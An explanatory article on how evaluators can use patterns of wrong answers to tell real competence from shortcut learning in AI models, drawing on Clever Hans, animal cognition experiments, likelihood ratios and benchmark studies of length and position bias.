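# Reading error patterns to tell competence from shortcut learning in AI models

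## Why can a test score not tell competence from a shortcut?

Error analysis is the study of which questions an AI model gets wrong and what it answers instead, to find out how it arrives at the answers it gets right. Developers and outside researchers judge models mostly by their scores on standard tests. A high score can come from the ability the test was meant to measure, or from some regularity in the questions that happens to lead to the same answers. Psychologists have had to choose between these kinds of explanation for animal behavior for more than a century, at least since a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, and some of their methods also apply to AI models.

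Two candidates can get the same test score when only one of them knows the subject. Suppose an exam has 100 questions with four options each. Its author wrote the right options more carefully than the wrong ones, and as a result the right option is also the longest in 80 questions. The length-picker knows nothing about the subject and always picks the longest option, and so scores 80%. The student knows the subject but makes mistakes on 20 questions, which could be any of the 100, and also scores 80%.

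An examiner who sees only the totals cannot tell the student from the length-picker, but their marked papers differ. The length-picker is right on all 80 questions where the longest option is correct and wrong on the other 20. The student has made about 16 mistakes among the 80 and about 4 among the 20, and has ticked both long and short options. If a student's 20 mistakes fell at random among the 100 questions, the chance that they would match the length-picker's exactly would be about one in 500 billion billion.

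Suppose the examiner then sets a second exam on the same subject and balances the lengths so that the longest option is right in only a quarter of the questions.

| | Longest option right (80 questions) | Longest option wrong (20 questions) | Score on first exam | Expected score on second exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-picker | 80 correct | 0 correct | 80% | 25% |
| Student | about 64 correct | about 16 correct | 80% | about 80% |

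When the longest option in a question is wrong, it is a lure, meaning the wrong answer that a suspected shortcut would produce. The second exam is a transfer test because subject knowledge still helps on it, but the length of the options no longer does.

### Models, benchmarks and abilities

A language model is a program that produces text. Developers train it on very large amounts of writing to predict the next word. The largest models have billions of adjustable parameters (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. This extra training typically combines worked examples of step-by-step reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that a program can check (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024, *Anthropocentric Bias in Language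 Model Evaluation*).

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the correct answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. A high-scoring model produced the right numbers, but it may not have reached them by reasoning.

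Performance is what a subject does on a given test. Competence is the ability that the test's makers want to measure, in a form the subject can use across all the cases a claim covers. A subject can perform well without competence, or badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf give the examples of a student who cheats and a student who knows the material but fails from nerves. Researchers disagree about how often AI models fail tests of abilities they have. A model with a high score may still lack the competence, like the student who cheats.

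Millière and Rathkopf also compare two programs that add numbers. One uses a general method, and the other looks sums up in a giant memorized table. Both give the same answer for any sum in the table, but only the first can add pairs of numbers that the table lacks. On their account, competence depends on how far the method generalizes, and the method need not resemble the one people use.

A cue is a feature of a test item or its setting that correlates with the right answer but isn't what the test is meant to measure, such as length in the constructed exam. A shortcut is a strategy that gives right answers on the test items but fails on other cases the tested ability should cover.

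Test items or their answers may also appear in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. A candidate who saw 80 of the 100 answers in advance and left the rest blank would also score 80%, and the blanks would be on the questions that had not leaked, however long their answer options were. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of test items as contamination, as well as exact copies. Such material gets in through scraped copies of the benchmark's files, blog posts, worked solutions, and the question-and-answer sets that developers use for later training. Sometimes a developer adds it deliberately to raise a score.

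In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) extend the term further, using "task contamination" for cases where the training data contain a benchmark's training examples rather than its test items. They suggest that a model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to work out the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may complete the next from a familiar pattern. It is arguable whether this should be called contamination, since people who do 10,000 exercises have usually learned the method, and the number of exercises doesn't show whether the model has.

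Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the general ability its makers claim it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for things they cannot observe directly, such as personality traits. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity. For the rest, readers have to trust that the score reflects the ability.

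### One behaviour, many processes

The constructed exam illustrates a general problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* quotes the primate researchers Michael Tomasello and Josep Call: "the exact same behavior may be underlain by very different cognitive mechanisms". Philosophers call a claim about the mechanism underdetermined when the evidence fits several hypotheses and is not enough to decide among them.

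Nwadike and colleagues sort the processes behind a model's right answers into three: memorization, association between words (which they call comprehension) and reasoning, by which they mean a search through intermediate steps. One question in MMLU, a benchmark of several thousand multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Anyone who has seen the phrase "appeal to ignorance" can answer, but the name is hard to derive otherwise. In a question from a common-sense benchmark, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the link between "people" and "populated" is enough to pick the option "populated areas". People cite both benchmarks in arguments about what models can do, but neither item requires much of what people would call reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues reach this conclusion by reading the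 items, which can show that a shortcut exists but not that a given model used it.

More questions of the same kind would not help. If the constructed exam had 10,000 questions in the same style, both candidates would still score 80%, and the examiner would know that figure more precisely but be no surer what produced it. Mitchell writes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that AI research has been slow to act on this. Almost all studies, according to Mitchell, report accuracy on one benchmark and leave out whether the model gives the same answer twice, whether harmless changes to a question change its answers, and how it solves the task.

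In 2022, Alex Taylor and colleagues proposed signature testing as a remedy in animal research. Unlike success testing, which checks whether an animal solves the task, signature testing has researchers examine the whole pattern of errors, limits and biases and keep only the hypotheses that can explain all of it. A signature is any such pattern that some explanations predict and others do not, such as the length-picker's 20 lures.

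In *Stress Testing Generalization*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave models a test close to the constructed exam. They took MMLU questions and had a language model lengthen either the right option or one wrong option, with instructions to add no hint of the answer. They checked 100 of the padded questions by hand and found one whose meaning had changed. Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 60.3% on the original questions, 89.0% with the right option padded and 36.3% with a wrong one padded. A pure length-picker would have scored 100% and then zero, while a model that ignored length would have stayed at 60%. The small model falls between the two, and its original score didn't show how much it relied on length. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o changed far less, from 85.2% on the original questions to 89.7% with the right option padded and 83.3% with a wrong one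 padded.

More capable models do not always have this immunity. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) asked models that read both images and text to choose which of four descriptions fitted a photograph. The photographs showed birds, dogs, aircraft, cars and food. On the bird photographs, with the species names left out, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini chose correctly 66% of the time when all four descriptions were short. Its accuracy fell to 44% when the three wrong descriptions were long and the right one was still short.

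Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also ran with reasoning, scored 54.5% under both of those conditions. Atabuzzaman and colleagues still report a loss for it because their baseline is the version in which all four descriptions are long, where it scored 65.3%. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, since a shorter description also gives the model less to match against the photograph. Claude's score rose to 80% when only the right description was long, so either length or the lack of detail in the short wrong descriptions still affected its choices. Padding an option changes more than its length unless the experimenter takes care, and the least confounded evidence in this study is the drop in o4-mini's score.

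### Horses, stars and moons

Researchers found the problem in image classifiers, programs that label pictures, before language models became widespread. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, a program made of many layers of simple connected units, and the other was an older type of classifier. Both reached excellent accuracy on categories such as "horse". Lapuschkin and colleagues then calculated how much each part of a photograph had contributed to its label. The horse and rider contributed most to the network's label, while the older classifier relied mostly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag naming their source.

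They confirmed the suspicion by editing photographs. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs considerably weakened the older classifier's decision but barely changed the network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's label from "car" to "horse". The older classifier also responded to riders and wooden hurdles, so it relied on a mixture of cues. The network used a shortcut for some aeroplanes, which it identified by the padding that developers had added to make the photographs square. Around aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue. The same program can use a sound method for one label and a shortcut for another, and an average score combines the results of both.

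In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped such cases under the term "shortcut learning" and illustrated them with a simple example. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when they broke the link between position and shape.

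At least three rules fit those training images: going by shape, going by location, or counting the white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three also give the right answer on test images from the same source, so those images can't show which rule a model learned. Telling the rules apart takes images that differ systematically from the training images, and each kind of change exposes a different rule. For example, varying the size of the shapes makes the pixel count fail but doesn't affect the location rule. An examiner therefore needs some idea of which shortcut to suspect before choosing the new images.

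Outside the laboratory, models are given new cases whether or not anyone has chosen them. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. A prospective buyer would have been wrong to rely on its accuracy at the original hospitals. Kearns likewise argues that people care less about a language model's score on a particular mathematics benchmark than about whether it can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file their taxes or price their insurance.

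### A shortcut relative to what?

Nothing in the star and moon images makes shape the correct rule and location the wrong one. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", although people often have firm expectations about it. Whether a rule counts as a shortcut therefore depends on what is being claimed about the model. The length-picker's 20 failures are ordinary inaccuracy if the claim is only that it predicts one author's answer key fairly well, but they are close to decisive evidence against the claim that it knows the subject.

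Claims about AI models are often vague. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmark articles they reviewed defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. They ask benchmark makers to first define what they are measuring and state what it includes and leaves out. One of their examples is AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. If a model solves such problems but fails when the numbers grow large, its errors weaken a claim about mathematics in general, but not one about competition problems as the organizers set them. Bean and colleagues also judge GSM8K to be a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but ask for greater clarity when people use its results as evidence of logical reasoning.

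Evaluators must specify which cases a claim of competence covers before they see the model's errors. Otherwise, someone defending the claim can always choose a range that excludes the failures, and a critic can just as easily choose one that includes them.

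## How have animal researchers used mistakes to expose hidden cues?

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, had spent four years teaching him with wooden pins, a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrots. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot. He added fractions, named dates and spelled words from a numbered table of letters, often for strangers while von Osten was away. In September 1904, a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager who knew how trainers signal to animals, tested him over two days and found no trick.

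In one of the commission's tests, Schillings, a zoologist and explorer who often exhibited Hans, gave the horse a number and left. Von Osten, who had not heard the number, then came in and asked for a calculation that started from it. They ran the test five times, and Hans nearly always tapped the starting number instead of the answer. The commission still found this surprising, since von Osten could hardly have signaled a number he did not know. But other people in the courtyard had heard it. Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, suggested that the horse had responded to one of them, but said chance may have played a part. Schillings had also confused matters in the first two runs by telling Hans to repeat the number.

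Oskar Pfungst, of Berlin's Psychological Institute, ran his own experiments on Hans that October and November. He first made sure that nobody present knew the answer. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials when Pfungst held up number cards that only the horse could see, and in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the result.

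Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders to block his view of the questioner. Hans answered correctly in two of the 35 trials where he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 trials where he managed to see the questioner. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort does not explain the failures.

An earlier test with smaller blinders had given a less clear result. Hans was right in 24% of the trials where he saw no one and in 72% of those where the observers could not tell whether he had peeked. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as unseen, so Hans appeared to get about half his answers right without seeing anyone, which would have suggested that he needed no visual signal.

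The signal was a change of posture. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the number they expected, they raised their heads with a slight jerk, and he stopped. They made these movements without knowing it. Once Pfungst could make the movements on purpose, he could choose the horse's mistakes. He told Hans to tap 13, stayed bent until he had counted 20, and got 20 taps. He asked for 3 plus 4, kept still until 14, and got 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results.

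Pfungst chose 20 and 14 as wrong answers that a horse following his posture would tap and a horse doing the calculation would not. The results also weakened an explanation from Hans's admirers, who said he lost respect for questioners who did not know the answer and played jokes on them. That would explain his failures with the hidden cards, but not why a joke would end exactly when Pfungst raised his head.

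### Errors that followed the questioner

Many of Hans's wrong answers were off by only one, as if he had worked out the answer and then lost count while tapping it. Pfungst compared two series of tests in which Schillings asked the questions, one on a good day and one when Schillings was nervous and easily distracted.

| Schillings's state | Tests | Correct | One tap too few | One tap too many | Two taps too many |
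|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrating well | 31 | 87% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Nervous, distracted | 40 | 40% | 2.5% | 40% | 8% |

According to Pfungst, a tense questioner jerks his head too early and a slack one too late. If Hans had simply been miscounting, he would have had no reason to tap too few times on Schillings's good days and too many on his bad ones. This evidence is weaker than the tests with blinders because Pfungst judged Schillings's concentration partly from what Schillings told him and partly from Hans's own behavior. He took it as a sign of a tense questioner when Hans often added a final tap with the left foot.

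When nobody knew the answer, Hans's errors depended on who was asking. Von Osten concentrated hard and waited, and Hans usually tapped far too many times, such as 14 for a card showing 8, 17 for a 10 and 9 for a 3. Count zu Castell concentrated less, and Hans tapped 2, 3 or 4 times for 13 of the count's 17 questions.

If Hans had been calculating, harder problems should have produced more mistakes. Pfungst did not sort the errors by arithmetical difficulty, but he did compare them by the number Hans had to tap. In the first half of Pfungst's own trials, Hans tapped a 2 correctly 92% of the time and a 7 only 53% of the time, so longer answers went wrong more often. But Hans did worst on the number 1, at 49%. Pfungst explained that a questioner who has just begun to concentrate finds it hard to relax after a single tap. In the second half of the trials, Hans tapped every number from 1 to 7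 correctly at least 86% of the time, and Pfungst credited the improvement to his own practice, not the horse's.

In the reading tests, Hans made more mistakes with the easier way of answering. He could show which placard carried a word by walking up to it or by tapping its place in the row. Tapping required him to count as well as read, yet he rarely failed at it, while he often walked to the wrong placard. This is the pattern to expect from a horse that depends on watching a person, because watching is harder while walking away.

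Hans's errors with colored cloths depended on where the cloths lay. When von Osten asked for a color, Hans fetched a cloth from a row of five to eight. In 73% of his 63 errors, he brought the cloth right next to the correct one, whatever its color. Picking at random among the wrong cloths would have produced a neighbor about 40% of the time in a row of five, and less often in a longer row. Von Osten had been turning his head and body toward the cloth he wanted, and a horse that follows the direction a person faces will confuse things that lie close together. Hans made fewer errors at the ends of the row, since the questioner could turn as far as he liked in that direction.

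Pfungst argued that the horse Hans relied on unintentional cues from his questioners, so he had trouble explaining cases in which Hans was right and the questioner was wrong. On 8 September, for example, Count zu Castell asked for the date, believing it was the 7th, and Hans tapped 8. Such stories did more than anything else for Hans's reputation, but Pfungst found only seven on record. He attributed four to questioners signaling Hans to stop too late, so that he tapped once or twice more than they expected and happened to give the correct answer. The other three records had too little detail to explain what happened.

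### Sorting a monkey's mistakes

In the 1940s the American psychologist Harry Harlow studied errors in animals that took no hints from a questioner. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reviews this work and later research. Harlow gave monkeys 344 problems, each with a new pair of objects, and food was under the same object on every trial of a problem. The monkeys could only guess on the first trial. On the second, they chose correctly 52% of the time in the first eight problems and over 90% of the time in the last 112, so they seemed to have learned how to learn a new problem from a single trial.

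Harlow found in 1950 that the errors monkeys made while learning were not random, and he sorted them into four main types. These included stimulus perseveration, in which a monkey kept choosing the same wrong object, producing a run of consecutive errors. Another was position preference, a minor source of error in which a monkey kept reaching to one side wherever the food was. In "response shift" errors, a monkey switched to the other object right after being rewarded for its choice. Harlow attributed these errors to a tendency to explore, and measured them by checking whether mistakes were more common after a rewarded choice than after an unrewarded one.

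The fourth type, differential cue errors, comes from the same ambiguity that led the network to tell stars from moons by their location. If the correct object is on the left in the first trial, a monkey that finds food there cannot know whether the food goes with the object or with the left side. Harlow compared errors on the trial when the correct object first changed sides with errors on similar trials when it had stayed put. Equal numbers mean the monkey was following the object, while more errors on the switch trials mean the side still influenced its choices. Harlow reported that the gap between the two error counts narrowed with training. Davis, McDowell and Thorson found in 1953 that such errors became rarer overall, but that the ratio of errors between the two kinds of trial, if anything, went up.

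Harlow concluded that the monkeys improved by dropping these bad habits. Medin objected that nobody could calculate what share of the choices each habit controlled, so there was no way to compare the habits' strength. The categories also covered only errors, so they missed the correct choices a habit produces. A monkey that always reaches left, for example, finds food about half the time.

In the 1930s the psychologist Isadore Krechevsky argued that rats facing a new problem try out one systematic "hypothesis" after another, such as always turning left. Marvin Levine turned this idea into a measurement method in 1959. He treated any consistent pattern of choices as a hypothesis, whether it led to errors or to food, and used the sequences of monkeys' choices to estimate how often they followed each one.

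Suppose a monkey gets 100 problems of three trials each, with the correct object on the left, then the right, then the left.

| What the monkey does | Result on the three trials | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Always reaches left | correct, wrong, correct | 10 |
| Always reaches right | wrong, correct, wrong | 10 |
| Sticks to a favorite object, which is the wrong one | wrong, wrong, wrong | 10 |
| Sticks to a favorite object, which is the correct one | correct, correct, correct | 10 |
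| Guesses wrong, then learns from it | wrong, correct, correct | 30 |
| Guesses right, then learns from it | correct, correct, correct | 30 |

The experimenter sees only the middle column and would find 40 perfect runs. Some come from learning and some from a lucky preference, but neither the runs themselves nor the overall score of 70% correct shows how many came from each. If the experimenter picks the correct object at random, however, a favorite will be wrong as often as it is correct, so the 10 runs of three errors imply about 10 perfect runs that came from preference. By the same reasoning, the 30 runs with a single error at the start imply about 30 perfect runs that came from learning. The two estimates add up to the 40 observed, which is a check on the assumptions.

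Levine tested his model similarly, using some sequences to predict how often others would occur, and the predictions were generally good. Real monkeys used only a few hypotheses. They preferred a side or an object, solved the problem, or chose at random.

Even a full account of the errors did not establish what the successful monkeys had learned. Medin built a computer model that used only expectations of reward, which carried over from one object to similar ones. Without any abstract rule, the model improved across problems much as monkeys do and made a similar mix of errors.

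### Taking the cues away one at a time

Researchers can also find out what an animal relies on by removing possible cues one at a time and seeing when it starts to fail. Many of these experiments use matching to sample, in which the animal sees one picture, the sample, and then has to pick the same picture from several options. *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations* recommends such experiments as a guide for testing language models. One of its examples is a 1967 study by Farrer, whose chimpanzees chose correctly more than 90% of the time. Further control conditions showed that they had learned 17 separate rules of the form "when this appears, choose that" instead of matching the pictures.

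Whether pigeons memorize answers or learn a general rule may depend on how many pictures they train with. In a 2008 study by Bodily and colleagues, pigeons trained with 24 pictures memorized the answers, while pigeons trained by the same procedure with larger sets, of up to 768, came to use a general matching rule. With the small set alone, neither a high score nor a failure to transfer to new pictures would have been good evidence about whether pigeons can grasp sameness.

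Zentall (2023), in *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, describes a finer test that replaces one option at a time. Some pigeons learned to choose the color that matched the sample, and others learned to choose the color that did not. A bird in the second group might see red and then have to choose yellow over red. It could succeed by learning "after red, choose yellow" or by learning to avoid whatever matches. Zentall and colleagues replaced one of the two options with a color the bird had never seen with that sample. If the bird had memorized yellow, removing yellow should make it choose wrongly more often, but a bird that avoids the match should keep choosing correctly. The results suggested that the birds were avoiding the match. The birds trained to match had learned to select the matching color, so both groups were using sameness,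 one to choose a color and the other to avoid it.

Removing one cue can introduce another. Brannon and Terrace tested whether macaques can judge the number of shapes in a picture. More shapes usually cover more of the picture, so a monkey could choose correctly by judging the total dark area. When the experimenters kept that area constant, pictures with more shapes had smaller ones, so a monkey could use size instead. They therefore varied the sizes too. They eventually used seven sets of pictures, each meant to rule out a different way of succeeding without judging number. A monkey that does well on all seven is probably not using any of those cues, though it could still be using one that nobody thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Julian Reiss for the principle that support for a hypothesis depends on how many rival hypotheses the evidence has eliminated and how plausible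 they were.

Sometimes the animal produces the cue by its own actions. On their first try, New Caledonian crows can pull up a string to get food hanging from it, and they seem to keep pulling because they see the food come closer. *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* (Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues, 2016) recounts two experiments that support this explanation. In one, the crows had a restricted view of the food. In the other, the string lay in loops, so the first pulls did not move the food. Performance fell sharply in both. A crow that had a sudden insight into how strings work should not have needed to see the food approach.

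### Signature testing

Many different mental processes could explain success on a task. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) call this the many-to-one mapping problem, and they proposed signature testing as an answer to it in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*. Taylor had already used the approach with Neilands and colleagues in an experiment on how crows come to drop stones.

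In earlier work by von Bayern and colleagues, crows learned to push down a platform with their beaks to release food. When a tube put the platform out of reach, some dropped stones down the tube without being trained to. They might have understood that the platform needs force and that heavy things supply it, or they might have learned only that something has to touch the platform, and used a stone in place of the beak.

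Neilands and colleagues then designed a test in which the two explanations predict different mistakes. A crow that understands force should prefer heavy objects, while one that only wants contact should not care about weight. The test used blocks of the same size in two colors, weighing either 15 grams or 1 gram. Only the heavy ones could trip the platform. After checking that the crows as a group did not favor either kind, the researchers let each of twelve birds push the platform 30 times with its beak and offered it five blocks of each weight.

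Only two of the twelve crows dropped any blocks. One dropped a single light block, got nothing and gave up. The other got the food in ten trials, but she dropped 22 light blocks and only 12 heavy ones. Success testing would record one crow that solved the problem and eleven that did not. Signature testing would treat her 22 useless light blocks as evidence that she did not understand force, because a bird that did would have had no reason to drop them.

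Before blaming a crow's failure on poor understanding, the researchers had to rule out simpler causes, such as being unable to feel the difference in weight or to resist a nearby light block. Such limits can be misleading. Zentall gives the example of rats that barely improved on problems like Harlow's when they had to tell objects apart by sight, but did about as well as monkeys when the experimenters used smells. Neilands and colleagues therefore trained the eleven unsuccessful crows to drop objects down the tube and tested them again. This time the birds chose a heavy block first in 125 of 140 trials. They could evidently tell the blocks apart and leave the light ones alone, but they may have gone by color rather than weight, because each bird's heavy blocks were the same color throughout.

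The study's main weakness is its small size. One bird is enough to support Neilands and colleagues' conclusion that crows can start dropping stones without attending to weight, but not to establish how New Caledonian crows in general solve the problem. The bird's behavior is also not enough to establish that it was thinking about contact rather than something neither explanation covers.

Another hint is that few of the crows dropped anything, a smaller share than in the original experiment. Von Bayern's crows had reached the platform through a short tube during training, so they were used to putting their beaks into one. Neilands and colleagues had removed the tube for that stage. They argue that such a small change in the apparatus should have made no difference if the crows understood force.

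## When does a wrong answer count as evidence?

The crow's 22 light blocks were evidence because they were more likely if she only wanted contact than if she understood force. An AI model's wrong answers can be evidence in the same way. Data support one explanation over another if they are more probable under the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* calls this the law of likelihood. The law measures the strength of the evidence by the likelihood ratio, the probability of the data under one explanation divided by their probability under the other. If the ratio is 1, the data favor neither explanation, even if the mistakes look odd.

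### The longest-option test

Suppose a candidate gets 20 questions wrong on an exam with four options per question. On 14 of them, they chose the lure, which here is the longest of the three wrong options.

The candidate may know the subject and have slipped at random, in which case each error had a 1/3 chance of landing on any given wrong option. Or the candidate may have chosen answers by length. Someone who always chose the longest option would never have ticked a shorter wrong one, so the 6 stray errors rule that out. But a candidate who usually chose by length could still have made them. Suppose such a candidate's wrong answers land on the lure with probability 0.8 and on each of the other two wrong options with probability 0.1.

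Every error on the lure multiplies the ratio by 0.8 ÷ 1/3, or 2.4, and every other error multiplies it by 0.1 ÷ 1/3, or 0.3. If the errors are independent of each other, the ratio for all 20 is

2.4¹⁴ × 0.3⁶ ≈ 153

The shortcut made these wrong answers about 153 times as probable as random slips did. The odds that the candidate used the shortcut also depend on how plausible it was beforehand. An examiner who thinks that 1 candidate in 100 chooses answers by length starts with odds of 1 to 99 and ends with odds of 153 to 99, a probability of about 61%. Statisticians known as likelihoodists would report only the ratio of 153 and leave the starting odds to each reader. The classical school of R. A. Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson rejects the law of likelihood.

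The result also depends on the probability of 0.8, which the examiner made up. Likelihoodists accept only hypotheses that give exact probabilities, and "the candidate is drawn to long options" doesn't give any. If the examiner had assumed a stricter shortcut, with a probability of 0.95 for the lure and 0.025 for each of the others, the same 20 errors would have favored random slips by about 2.4 to 1. Measuring such figures is better, for example by giving the exam to people who have never studied the subject and telling them to choose by length.

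### Choosing a fair rival

Random error is easy to rule out as an explanation, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) gave language models 3,202 four-option questions that real students had also answered. When the smallest model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer 52% of the time, their second most common 33% and their third 16%. Larger models chose the most common one up to 59% of the time.

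Which wrong answer a model picks can also depend on who wrote it. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a study of social reasoning about young children, used questions with one wrong option written by a human expert and two written by a language model. Across 7,645 wrong answers from 17 models, the expert's option accounted for 22.1%, compared with the 33.3% expected from an even split. The share was nearly the same for models from the same family as the one that wrote the other options, so membership in that family does not seem to explain the gap.

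Test designers often want each wrong option to draw at least about 5% of candidates, according to *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), but some attract almost nobody. If one of three wrong options is that implausible, a knowledgeable candidate who makes a careless error is effectively choosing between the other two, so the baseline probability of each, given an error, is nearer 1/2 than 1/3.

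In the constructed exam, the longest wrong option might also have the most tempting content. If it would draw half of an ordinary candidate's errors, and the others a quarter each, the ratio in favor of the shortcut falls from 153 to about 3. Beating the 1/3 baseline shows only that the errors were not evenly spread, and few people would have expected an even spread anyway. Researchers sometimes call such a baseline the null hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on comparative cognition warns that this name suggests a privileged status, which no rival explanation deserves without reasons.

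It is harder to rule out a candidate who knows the subject but is distracted by length when unsure. Suppose that when this candidate answers wrongly, it chooses the lure with probability 0.6 and each of the other wrong options with probability 0.2.

| Explanation | Chance that an error is on the lure | Chance for each other wrong option | Probability of the 20 errors, relative to random slips | Expected score if all options are equally long |
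|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the subject, slips at random | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | about as before |
| Goes by length | 0.8 | 0.1 | 153 | 25% |
| Knows the subject, distracted by length when unsure | 0.6 | 0.2 | 175 | well above 25% |

The distracted candidate fits the errors about as well as the shortcut does, with a ratio of about 1.14 in favor of distraction. Ten times as many errors in the same proportions would raise the ratio to only 3.7, and even that would depend on the invented figures 0.8 and 0.6.

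To separate the two, the examiner has to change the questions. If all four options are equally long, a candidate who goes by length can only guess, and should get 25% right. A knowledgeable candidate may lose some correct guesses that were based on length, so suppose their expected score is 70%. If the candidate gets 7 of 10 such questions right, the ratio is about 86 to 1 in favor of knowledge. For 14 of 20, it is about 7,500 to 1.

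Atabuzzaman and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small Alibaba model, to match bird photographs to descriptions that didn't name the species. When all four descriptions were long, the model chose correctly 65% of the time, far more often than it could have by judging length alone. When only the correct description was short, its accuracy fell to 27%. This suggests the model could match birds to descriptions, but length often overrode that ability.

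They also blurred the photographs, which should make a model less sure. Accuracy was then 35% with four short descriptions, and fell to 12% when they lengthened the three wrong ones. The right description was equally short both times, so the drop can't come from a loss of detail in it, and 12% is well below the 25% that guessing would give. Atabuzzaman and colleagues argue that the model relies on length when the visual evidence is weak. But accuracy differed by 67 points between long and short right answers on clear photographs and by 72 points on blurred ones, so length had nearly as much influence on the clear photographs. Length therefore influenced the model even when it was sure, unless it was also unsure about most of the clear photographs.

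### What to look for in the errors

The longest-option test uses only which wrong answer the candidate chose. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, applied the same kind of evidence to 189 language models and 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. They started from the nominal response model, which the statistician R. Darrell Bock published in 1972 for human tests. It gives a test-taker one number for ability, θ, and gives each option k two numbers, a and c:

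probability of choosing option k = exp(aₖθ + cₖ) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all options

The number c sets how attractive an option is to a test-taker of average ability, and a sets how that attraction changes as ability rises. In one science question where the right answer was "the Sun", Fei and colleagues treat "Saturn" as a mistake that reflects partial knowledge. Marking answers only as right or wrong would group it with mistakes that reflect none. When they estimated the models' abilities from wrong answers alone, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.943 with the ranking based on all the answers.

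Fei and colleagues also added a term for something like the distracted candidate. It gives more weight to a language model's habits, such as preferring the option in a certain position, when a question is harder for that model. With this and other additions, their method correctly predicted whether an answer would be right in 84.0% of cases held out of the fitting, compared with 82.3% for the best rival method that used only whether answers were right or wrong. These figures cover all the additions together, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the habits term. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and might show different habits if they could.

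If models fall back on habits when a question is too hard, their wrong answers are a biased sample of their behavior. Errors come mostly from the questions where the model was least sure, and it may have used a different method on those than on the questions it got right.

Sometimes it is more useful to look at which questions a model got wrong. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines the answers of 1,348 models to BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. One task, Web of Lies, has 250 yes-or-no puzzles about who is telling the truth.

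| Model | Right when the answer is "Yes" | Right when the answer is "No" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 122 of 122 | 0 of 128 | 49% |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0 of 122 | 128 of 128 | 51% |
| calme | 111 of 122 | 118 of 128 | 92% |

BgGPT almost certainly answered "Yes" every time, and Hebrew-Gemma "No". The records show only whether each answer was right, but each question had two options, so splitting the results by correct answer points to these fixed replies. The overall scores alone would not reveal them, because both are almost the same as that of a model that guessed at random.

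Milder versions of this pattern are harder to interpret. Two variants of the model Mistral 7B got 109 and 113 of 250 questions right on a task about humorous misspellings of names. The first did about 30 percentage points better than the second when the right answer was option A, and about 35 points worse when it was option C. The variants might be biased toward certain letters, certain positions in the list or something about the options themselves. To test the effect of letters, Luo and colleagues changed them for 18 models while keeping the options' wording and order. The models chose the same option as before in 57% of cases and the same letter in 19%. Letters alone therefore explain few of the choices, but each option also kept its place in the list, so the test can't separate the effect of wording from that of position.

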